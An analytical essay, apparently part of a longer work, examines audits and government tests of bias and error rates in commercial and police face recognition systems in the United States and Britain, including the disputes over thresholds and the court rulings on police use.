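| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21 | 2 |
| Face++ | 34 | 4 |
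| IBM | 34 | 17 |
| Kairos | not tested | 23 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31 |

Amazon's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The three companies in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 6 to 8 points, so they had not made these gains by doing worse on everyone else.

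Raji and Buolamwini concluded that publicly naming the companies had worked. They are probably right, since three firms released improved versions within seven months and two of them mentioned the audit when they did. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested those two in 2017, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The three companies may also have tuned their products to portraits of legislators. The auditors had not given them the photographs, but *Gender Shades* described the collection in enough detail for a company to rebuild it.

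IBM had run its own copy of the test on the new version of its software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. The results differed largely because IBM counted only answers that its software gave a confidence score above 99%. The auditors counted whichever answer the software scored as more likely, as a customer who simply used the product would do.

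IBM's method can hide the problem it was supposed to measure. In the 2017 test, the software's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but as low as about 75% for darker-skinned women. Applying a 99% cut-off to that version would have excluded many darker-skinned women from the calculation, and the software would have looked accurate on those who remained. IBM's figure would be fair for a customer who also discards every answer below 99%, but that customer would need to know how many people in each group the software then fails to classify.

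The auditors' figures have a milder version of the same flaw, because they leave out photographs in which the software found no face. Buolamwini began her research after encountering that failure.

### Members of Congress and 25,000 arrest photographs

In July 2018, the ACLU tested whether Amazon's Rekognition could tell one person from another, which *Gender Shades* had not tested. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes how the group built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for every member of the House and Senate. It used Amazon's default settings and paid $12.33 for the whole test. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

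The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, or about 5%. But it compared each member with 25,000 photographs, making about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 matched one photograph, the software was wrong about once in 480,000 comparisons. Both figures are correct, but neither gives the error rate of a police search, which depends on the size of the database. At the same rate per comparison, a search of a million photographs would return about two false matches on average.

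Snow also reported that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 of the 28 false matches, which means the software wrongly matched roughly 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the white members. If race had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have occurred by chance less than 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

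It is less clear that the software caused the disparity. If Black people were overrepresented among the arrest photographs, a Black member of Congress would have had more potential lookalikes in the database than a white member, so even software that treated all faces equally would have matched Black members by mistake more often. The ACLU did not share its data, so nobody could check. Police databases may be just as unbalanced, so people could still be wrongly stopped. But the cause affects the remedy, since a more accurate algorithm would not correct an unbalanced database.

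The test could also detect only false matches. Presumably none of the members were in the arrest database, so there were no correct matches for Rekognition to miss, and the ACLU learned nothing about how often it would fail to identify a wanted person.

### Amazon's reply about the settings

Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the wrong match threshold. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that sells Rekognition, wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that the 80% default suited many general purposes but that Amazon recommended 99% for police. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who gave a lower minimum for police, 95%, and said that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals." Amazon also repeated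 the ACLU's search at 99% with a larger database and got no false matches.

A similarity score of 99% does not mean there is a 99% chance that two photographs show the same person. If the person being searched for is not in the database, every match is wrong, whatever its score.

Amazon's reply was good as a claim about what Rekognition could do, because the ACLU's headline described only one setting. The ACLU could have answered the objection in advance by publishing the scores that the software reports with every match. Readers would then have seen how many of the 28 false matches would have remained at thresholds of 95% and 99%.

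But a stricter threshold causes more misses, and Amazon did not publish a miss rate for its own search. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's only publicly known police customer, had prepared a slide showing a correct identification with a score of 96.03%. At the recommended 99% threshold, the software would have missed this match. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined by Its Only Known Police* describes the slide, which the ACLU obtained through a records request.

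Gizmodo also asked the sheriff's office which threshold it used. A spokesperson replied, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Amazon told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99% recommendation were not using the product irresponsibly, and would not say whether it tracked its customers' settings. Its documentation allowed police to go below 99% for some purposes, such as finding missing people. An analyst in a neighbouring county had described Rekognition's documentation as "very lacking or wrong".

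Amazon was asking the public to judge Rekognition at a setting that was not the default, that Amazon did not require, and that its known police customer did not use. This is the most important objection to Amazon's position, and I think Amazon's reply does not answer it.

The sheriff's office also defended its practice, saying that it treated the results as leads and that its policy did not allow investigators to act on a lead alone. If officers expect most candidates on a list to be wrong, a false match at an 80% threshold is not the same as a false accusation, and the ACLU's test overstates the danger. Without a threshold, though, the software can return candidates even when the right person is not in the database, and avoiding a false accusation then depends on the officer's ability to reject a lookalike.

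### Amazon's replies about the task and the version

Wood answered Raji and Buolamwini in January 2019, in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that they had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition has one feature that describes a face, including its likely gender, and another that matches faces. Wood wrote that the two use different technology and training data, so errors in one cannot show how accurate the other is. Visionics had similarly blamed its poor results at a distance in 2000 on having entered the wrong product.

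Wood was right that a gender classification test cannot measure face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru had called for further work on whether the gaps appeared in identification and verification. But Raji and Buolamwini had set out to test gender classification, which Amazon also sold. Buolamwini argued that police could use gender labels to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. If the software labels a woman as a man, a search restricted to women will miss her.

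The objection also did not answer the ACLU, which had tested matching. Direct evidence about other companies' recognition software soon followed. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told Congress about a government-backed study of 11 commercial systems, published that February. In that study, the amount of light a person's skin reflected affected accuracy more than any other factor examined, and the systems were also slower with darker-skinned people.

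Wood next objected that the auditors had tested an outdated version of Rekognition in August 2018, before Amazon made significant improvements in November. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions. She asked how many had adopted the new one, but Amazon gave no figure.

The date limits what the audit could prove about Rekognition in 2019, but it doesn't make the August result wrong. Any audit takes months to write up, so a company that updates its product often could dismiss every audit as out of date. To show that an update has fixed the problem, the company needs to repeat the auditor's test or let the auditor repeat it.

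Amazon instead cited its own test of the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in how accurately that version classified gender, but published neither the photographs nor the error rates. Amazon also grouped people by ethnicity, whereas the audit had grouped them by skin type, and people of one ethnicity can have very different skin types. A group of artificial intelligence researchers made this point in an open letter that April, according to DevClass' *AI researchers call on AWS to stop flogging face recog tech*.

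Wood reported that, in a matching test, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million images and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. He again gave no miss rate.

He also complained that he did not know what confidence threshold the auditors had used and that Amazon could not reproduce their results. But *Gender Shades* described the auditors' method in detail, which weakens this objection. The open letter's signatories added that IBM and Microsoft had reproduced comparable results. Wood offered to work with the researchers and wrote that they had not accepted.

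An independent government test could have settled much of this, but NIST tests software that developers send to it. Wood wrote that Rekognition "can't be 'downloaded'" for testing outside Amazon because it combined several models and ran on many of the company's machines. He said Amazon would welcome the chance to help NIST test it over the internet. The technical difficulty may have been real, but without a NIST test the public had only the auditors' figures, which Amazon rejected, and Amazon's own, which nobody else could check.

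### What NIST found in 189 algorithms

*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, which NIST published in December 2019, was the agency's first large study of how face recognition accuracy varies between groups of people. NIST tested 189 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, but none from Amazon, on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people.

NIST had race data only for its mugshots. For the other photographs it used country of birth, limiting that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to race.

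In the study, misses often varied between groups by a factor of less than 3. False matches varied more, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100, according to NIST's summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces. With good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe.

Those figures come from comparisons of one photograph with another. NIST also had the algorithms search a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, and in those searches the false match rate was higher for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that this did not happen with every algorithm, and that the algorithms that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate.

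Critics and the industry both used the study to support their positions. Raji and Fried cite NIST's work as confirmation that the disparities found in the gender audits also occur in face recognition. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, emphasised that only 4 of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group.

A critic and a vendor can describe the same test results differently and both be correct. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 in one group and one pair in 1,000 in another. The critic would report that the second rate is 100 times the first, while the vendor would report that it is only 0.1%.

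Which figure matters more depends on the use. At a passport gate that compares each traveller with one photograph, an impostor from the worse-treated group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through if the false match rate is 0.1%. In a search of a million mugshots from that group, the same rate would produce about 1,000 false matches, compared with 10 at the lower rate. At the association's limit of 1%, there would be 10,000. A false match rate just below 1% is therefore not reassuring for a police search, where the force would have to use a much stricter threshold or look only at the top few candidates.

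The study also suggests a limit to Amazon's advice to raise the threshold. A higher threshold reduces false matches for everyone, but it may not reduce the ratio between groups. If it cuts both rates in the example by nine-tenths, people in the second group are still 100 times as likely to be wrongly matched. Both groups benefit, but the police still place most of the remaining risk on the second group.

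NIST's finding about the best algorithms is the strongest evidence against the claim that face recognition is inevitably biased, but it helps only buyers who choose one of those algorithms. U.S. Customs and Border Protection responded to the study by defending its use of face recognition and describing its steps to make the technology more reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. An agency can reasonably make that argument if NIST has tested the algorithm it uses, but a police force using Rekognition could not, because nobody outside Amazon knew whether Rekognition would have ranked with the best or the worst.

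### What the audits changed

The clearest effect was on the products. Microsoft reduced its gap between groups from 21 points to 2, which suggests that a company could fix much of the problem within months once it had a reason to. But the fix was to gender classification, and the same companies' matching software didn't necessarily improve. Some of the work also intruded on people's privacy. IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs people had posted on Flickr, without asking whether they wanted to help train face recognition.

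The audits also gave opponents evidence to take to Amazon and Congress. Shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. The open letter of April 2019 made the same demand and had 55 signatories when DevClass reported on it, including eight from Google and a former chief scientist at AWS. In May, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition.

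In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, the three American companies changed their policies. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until the federal government regulated it.

The audits probably helped make these decisions possible, but they can't be the whole explanation. Amazon had known about the ACLU's result for almost two years and had spent much of that time disputing it. The protests made selling surveillance software to police more embarrassing without changing its accuracy. The pauses were voluntary, so they did not apply to other vendors, and any of the three companies could reverse its decision.

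### What outsiders could not see

None of the audits showed how often American police had investigated the wrong person because of face recognition. To estimate that, an auditor would need the photographs police searched with, the database they searched, the threshold or number of candidates they asked for, and a record of what the officers did next. The ACLU had to use official portraits, 25,000 arrest photographs and Amazon's default settings instead. Portraits are much better than most pictures from a shop camera, which would tend to make the test too easy. Amazon's low default threshold made false matches more likely than a 99% threshold would have. Without the police records, nobody can tell which difference had the larger effect.

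Buolamwini told Congress that American police departments did not report how accurate their face recognition systems were in real use, and that no law required them to report this or meet an accuracy standard. She also warned that researchers who test commercial products for bias may risk breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and asked Congress to protect them. A vendor that can forbid testing in its terms of use has some control over whether unfavourable evidence exists.

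Without waiting for Congress to act, buyers can refuse to purchase a face recognition system that hasn't been tested on people like those who will use it. A landlord in Brooklyn could have done so in 2019, when 134 tenants opposed a plan to install a StoneLock face recognition entry system. More than 90% of the residents were people of colour, and many were women, children or elderly. According to Buolamwini, the landlord had not asked how accurate the system was on these groups, and StoneLock had told tenants that 40% of the 100 largest American companies used its technology. Those companies' employees might look very different from the tenants, so the figure didn't show how well the system would work in the building.

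### Who should choose the setting

An outsider who wants to know how a product affects the public should test it at the setting police use. If police and the vendor won't reveal that setting, the default is a reasonable choice. The vendor selected it, and Buolamwini pointed to NIST research showing that users of face analysis software often leave the defaults alone. The vendor and its customers have the evidence about the real setting, so they should have to produce it if they want the public to disregard a test at the default.

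Amazon could easily have done more than recommend a 99% threshold to police. Rekognition ran on Amazon's own computers, which was the company's reason for not sending it to NIST, so Amazon could have made 99% the default for police accounts or asked officers to record a reason for going lower. It could then have said truthfully that the 80% threshold had nothing to do with policing.

A fixed threshold of 99% would not have suited every use. Police looking for a missing child might reasonably accept 50 wrong candidates for a better chance of finding the right one, while police deciding whom to stop in the street should not. This is a good reason for the vendor not to choose one setting for everyone, and to publish the false match and miss rates for each group at several settings so that the police and the public can compare them. *Gender Shades* had criticised the products it tested for returning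 only "male" or "female", which prevented customers from making that comparison.

Testing at several threshold settings would also have made the argument between Amazon and the ACLU much shorter. The ACLU could not have relied on the least flattering threshold, which would have kept Amazon from dismissing the result by naming a different one. The choice of setting still matters. In British government tests published in December 2025, police search software wrongly matched Black and Asian people more often than white people at some settings.

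Someone still has to decide which of the published settings police may use. Wood wrote in 2018 that it was "a very reasonable idea" for the government to specify the confidence levels it wanted police to meet. The researchers who signed the open letter disagreed with Wood about almost everything else, but they too objected that no law or required standard governed how police used Rekognition. Until a legislature set a standard, each police department made its own choice, and the department in Washington County had chosen to have no threshold.

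## Whether the police must look for failures themselves

American auditors had to guess at the settings police used because the police had the records. A force that runs face recognition cameras is usually the only party able to find out how often they go wrong, for the same reason. Several European forces ran their own trials of live face recognition from 2016. In 2020 a British court ruled that one of these forces had broken the law, partly because it had never checked its software for bias.

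### Four trials without a pass mark

In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, Yeung and Li compare trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice. They conclude that the police failed to specify in advance what result would count as a success.

| Trial | What the police tested | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–2019 | Ten live operations, with watch lists of 42 to 2,401 people | Correct alerts, false alerts and arrests |
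| South Wales, 2017–2020 | 69 live operations, including football matches, concerts and a peaceful protest | Correct and false alerts |
| Berlin, 2017–2018 | Software from three vendors, on volunteers at a railway station | Volunteers recognised and missed |
| Nice, 2019 | One vendor's software, on eight volunteers at a carnival entrance over three days | Results of staged scenarios, such as finding a lost child |

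Berlin's trial had the best design. It recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and gave each a transmitter that showed when they had passed the cameras, so the testers could count misses. But the interior ministry had not defined the "efficiency" it was looking for, so it could choose the most favourable figure. It announced an accuracy of 80%, while Yeung and Li cite a later study that puts the success rate between 12% and 65.8%.

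In Nice, one of the eight volunteers wore a disguise and another supplied a 40-year-old photograph. These were sensible tests, but with eight people the margin of error is about 35 percentage points, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the airport trials. The city still called the trial a success and announced plans for longer ones.

The London and South Wales police searched for people who were actually wanted, so nobody could count how many of them walked past unnoticed. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) also kept changing the size and make-up of its watch lists, which made its trials hard to compare. South Wales Police said only that it wanted to test "overall utility". It hoped to learn whether the cameras prevented crime, but researchers from Cardiff University could not measure any effect.

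In London the definition of success also tended to expand. The stated aim was always to find wanted people, but officers claimed that the cameras also disrupted and deterred crime and reassured the public. When people avoided the cameras, some officers took it as a sign that the system was working. One trial took place at a shopping centre in Stratford, although local intelligence showed that offences were concentrated some distance away.

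The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, evaluated the London trials for the Met and concluded that live face recognition would help the force stop dangerous people. Yeung and Li call that conclusion "methodologically indefensible" because the NPL had no figures for misses and no stated criteria for success. They are right that the data could not prove it. The trials led to nine arrests, but that doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, or what the same officers would have achieved without them. The Met adopted the technology permanently in January 2020, and its announcement did not mention the trials' findings.

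### One set of results, two error rates

In the ten London operations, the cameras scanned about 18,260 faces. Officers approached people after an alert on 27 occasions, and 10 of those alerts proved correct, which leaves 17 mistakes. The error rate can be worked out in two ways:

- As a share of the people officers approached, it is 17 / 27, or 63%.
- As a share of all the faces scanned, it is 17 / 18,260, or 0.09%, which is about one in 1,100.

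Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed some of the trials as independent evaluators, used the first method. In the deployments they studied, police considered 26 matches credible enough to act on, and identity checks confirmed only 8 of them (31%). Officers may have lost some of the other 18 people in the crowd, so at most 69% of the matches were wrong. The error rate would be higher if it included the alerts that operators had already dismissed. In 2018 The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm* reported that 98% of all the Met's alerts were false.

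The Met prefers the second method, as in its figure of 12 false alerts in more than three million faces. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, cites the Met's experience as about "1 in 230,000 recognitions being incorrect", which is close to the Met's rate per face scanned. A reader could easily take "recognitions" to mean matches and conclude that an alert is almost never wrong.

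The rate of false alerts per face scanned measures a passer-by's risk, while an officer responding to an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. During one London trial, five plain-clothes officers led a 14-year-old Black schoolboy by the wrists into a side street before discovering that the alert was a mistake.

### What the court required in Bridges

Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner backed by the human rights group Liberty, challenged the South Wales trials in court. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found them unlawful. Yeung and Li describe five steps in its reasoning.

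1. Scanning faces in a public place interferes with people's right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.
2. The police did not need a new statute, because their general common law powers were a sufficient basis for using the cameras.
3. Their rules were nevertheless too loose. A watch list could include "other persons where intelligence is required", and the policy set no real limits on where the cameras could go. Individual officers therefore had too much discretion, and the interference was not "in accordance with the law".
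4. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate because it had wrongly assumed that there was no interference with privacy.
5. The force had also failed to meet its equality duty.

The equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software made more mistakes with women or with ethnic minorities. It relied on the vendor's assurance that the training photographs were diverse, but the vendor kept those photographs secret. Although nobody had proved that the software was biased, the court held that the force had breached the duty, because the duty was its own and it could not meet it by repeating a claim it had no evidence for.

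This duty is close to a burden of production. A public body that has made no reasonable attempt to find out whether its software is biased can lose, even if the person suing it has no evidence of bias. This helps critics, who seldom have access to the software. A vendor's trade secrets don't excuse a police force from the duty.

But the ruling doesn't require a force to prove that its software is free of bias before using it, or to keep the gap between groups below any particular size. The equality duty also doesn't require it to measure how many wanted people the cameras miss, or whether the cameras reduce crime. And because "due regard" is a duty to consider the evidence, a force that finds bias and considers it carefully may be able to keep using the software.

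Access to the training data would help a police force judge the software, but it isn't essential, contrary to what Yeung and Li write. Buolamwini and Gebru measured bias in three products without seeing any vendor's training photographs, and a force can do the same by testing the software on volunteers.

After the judgment, forces stopped live deployments for nearly two years but kept searching stored images. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, searches of the national police database rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022.

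### Testing live cameras on volunteers

In August 2021 the Met won government funding to test how accurate face recognition was and how evenly it treated different groups. National Physical Laboratory (2023) reports the results for the NEC software that both the Met and South Wales Police used.

The National Physical Laboratory has since reused the data to test other products, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the testers collected it. They recruited 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets and mixed them into the crowd at five real deployments in 2022. The testers asked each volunteer to walk past the cameras ten times and scanned a badge after each walk, so they knew how many matches the system should have made. To build large watch lists, they added about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly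 equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.

This test was much closer to the trial Tampa needed than anything police had done before on a British street. The conditions still made the software's task a little easier, because the volunteers' reference photographs were new, the weather was bright, and the testers asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras.

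At a threshold of 0.6, the NEC software produced one false alert for every 6,000 people when the watch list had 10,000 entries, and one for every 60,000 when it had 1,000. The laboratory judged the software's results equitable at that threshold.

Essex Police then bought software from another company, Corsight, but quoted accuracy figures from the test of NEC's product, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A test of another company's software is hardly better evidence than the assurance the court had rejected in *Bridges*. Essex paused its cameras, and in March 2026 the laboratory published a test of the Corsight software. With a watch list of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the listed volunteers and produced one false alert per 5,700 passes. The laboratory judged it equitable at a threshold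 of 55 but not at 50.

The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 55, even with a watch list of 180,000, only three volunteers set off false alerts, which is too few to show a difference between groups even if one exists. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the system is biased. That does little harm when false alerts are so rare, but a police force shouldn't present the result as proof that the software treats everyone equally.

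The same report cites guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police, which is the closest thing British police have to a pass mark. The guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. This limit is lenient, since it would have allowed the Met almost 3,000 false alerts among three million faces, when there were actually 12. The London trials would have just met it if only their 17 mistaken approaches were counted as false alerts. A limit on false alerts also doesn't set how many wanted people the cameras must find.

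### A threshold raised and then lowered

The most serious bias was found in the older tool that had stayed in use throughout. Police across Britain use software from Cognitec to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that software on the same 401 volunteers against a database of about 180,000 photographs. In 3,513 searches for people in the database, the software ranked the right person first all but three times. Another 3,914 searches were for people not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a mistake. The table shows how often each kind of search returned a match.

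| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

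At a setting of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a wrong match as a search for a white woman. At 0.70, it was only about five times as likely, but the lower setting was worse for Black women because nearly three-quarters of searches for them returned a wrong match.

A false match can harm the person in the database whose photograph is returned, since police may then treat that person as a suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as national arrest figures. Among the three groups studied, Black women account for about 1% of arrests but would account for 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70.

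The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says that the bias appeared "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. The laboratory's figures imply that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the bias was substantial. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so the software has many more strangers to confuse with the person in the picture.

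Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the police had known about the problem for over a year, since police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

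That is a large drop, and police had a reasonable concern. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 correct matches in every 100, but those searches used good photographs. Pictures from a shop camera or a doorbell tend to score lower even when the match is right, so a high threshold would probably lose more correct matches.

But the figures don't show how many good leads the police lost. A possible match can be wrong, and the higher threshold was meant to remove wrong candidates. Of every 100 searches, some of the 42 that stopped returning anything would have returned only innocent people. To find out how many, the council could have taken a few hundred solved cases, run the original pictures again at the higher threshold, and counted how often the offender still appeared. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote don't include such a count.

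The council had looked for bias and considered what it found, unlike South Wales Police before *Bridges*. In its documents, it weighed the reduction in bias against the loss of leads, and a lawyer could argue that this amounts to due regard. Fussey told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. He may be right, but a challenger would probably need a stronger argument than the police's failure to test.

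Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version of its software and that later versions had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Amazon had made a similar objection to its auditors. In this case the laboratory had tested the version the police were using, so the objection applied to the Home Office's use of old software and not to the test.

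The Home Office said that two people check every match before police act on it, that it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant bias, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee the forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

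The ICO then audited five forces. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that the ICO found inconsistent compliance, with worse results for searches of stored images than for live cameras. Eight months after the Home Office published the bias findings, the ICO still listed checking that systems were accurate and reducing the risk of bias among the improvements needed. It recommended that forces throughout England and Wales learn from the audits.

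### A policy can be lawful without evidence that it works

In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watch list. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Met adopted that September.

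The claimants relied on the part of *Bridges* about discretion, arguing that the policy still left officers too free to decide where to put the cameras, why, and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live face recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. It also sets criteria for watch lists and requires an assessment of proportionality before each deployment. The court concluded that the Met had corrected the faults identified in *Bridges*.

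The court did not decide whether the cameras work. It said the merits of the technology were not its concern and refused to admit expert reports on how effective the cameras were and how much of London they could cover. Thompson and Carlo had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. Page (*The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, 2026) points out that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

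The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, welcomed the judgment and added that live face recognition "works". The Met's arrest figures are evidence for that, but the judgment is not. The claimants had challenged only the Met's rules, which were clear, so the force won without having to show that the cameras were effective. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* asked the public to help pay for an appeal.

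### The rail trial

British Transport Police began its own face recognition pilot in London stations in early 2026 to assess how effective the technology was on the railway and whether to keep it. In its published questions and answers, the force didn't state what result would lead it to keep or drop the technology. It relied on accuracy tests of the NEC software that other forces had commissioned, and it set the threshold at 0.64 to reduce bias.

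By June the trial's only alert had been the false one described earlier. In August the force extended the trial to November and expanded it to Underground stations (British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by late September the force had spent about £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

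The force said it had deliberately set a high bar for the offenders it was looking for, Jaffer reports in *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*. Its watch list contained only people whom the force itself wanted for serious offences. This explanation is plausible, and a comparison with the Met supports it. In Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the Met's fixed cameras, also with one false alert (Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). But that pilot led to 170 arrests in six months, according to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. Since the false alert rates were so similar, the most likely reason for the difference in arrests is who was on the watch lists and whether they came past the cameras.

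It is also possible that the software missed wanted people who passed the station cameras. As in Tampa, nobody could tell. British Transport Police could have found out cheaply by adding a few dozen of its own staff to the watch list and sending them through the stations at rush hour.

Extending the trial was not necessarily a mistake, because more stations and more time might provide enough evidence if the first six months had produced too little. But another three months of the same trial could end with the same result and two explanations. If the watch list was too short to produce any matches, the force should have changed the list or used volunteers before adding stations.

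### Whether testing changes decisions

Testing has had some effect on British policing. British Transport Police used the laboratory's work to choose its threshold, and the Home Office bought a replacement for the Cognitec software. But the Met adopted live face recognition in 2020 without mentioning its trial results, the police chiefs dropped the higher threshold within a month, and the rail trial expanded after finding nobody.

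Police seem to have acted on test results when doing so did little to hinder their work. A strict threshold on a street camera still lets the Met make hundreds of arrests a year. On the national database, a strict threshold cut the number of searches that produced a possible match by three-quarters, and the police decided that this lost them too many leads. They may have been right, but the organisations that wanted the leads made the decision themselves, in private.

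Publishing the test results put more pressure on the police than the duty to test did. For over a year after September 2024, the police knew about the bias but the regulator did not. When the Home Office published the results, it also announced an inspection, and the ICO demanded an explanation. A duty to test would therefore be more useful if it came with a duty to publish the results within, say, three months.

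It would be worth even more if a bad result changed the default. The police chiefs could have kept the higher threshold in place until forces showed how many correct identifications they were losing because of it. British Transport Police could have announced at the start that the rail trial would end unless the cameras recognised at least 80% of volunteers and led to a certain number of arrests. Neither rule would have banned the technology, and both numbers would have been open to argument. But the police would have had to produce evidence to continue, whereas in the autumn of 2024 forces only had to complain that they were getting fewer leads.

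## Who is able to show harm

The British police chiefs knew that their software was biased, but an American arrested because of a false match usually knows at first only that the police have the wrong person. To show that face recognition caused the arrest, that person needs several records that other people hold.

| What the person needs to know | Why it matters | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
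| That someone ran a search | Otherwise the arrest looks like an ordinary mistake by a witness | The investigating officer and whoever ran the search |
| Which picture they used | A dark or blurred picture makes a false match more likely | The police, and often the shop or bank that supplied it |
| The software, database and settings | Error rates differ between products and thresholds | The agency that runs the system, and the vendor |
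| The other candidates and their scores | Another candidate may be the culprit | The agency that ran the search, if it kept the list |
| What the police did next | They may have found evidence of innocence and left it out | The investigating officer |

Sometimes even the police lack records of the face recognition search. Kimberlee Williams, of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, traces the match to a bank investigator who sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that "facial recognition software" had identified her, but not who had run it or how. Police in two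 other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, accuse the police of concealing the search from the court, but by their account two of the three forces may not have known about it.

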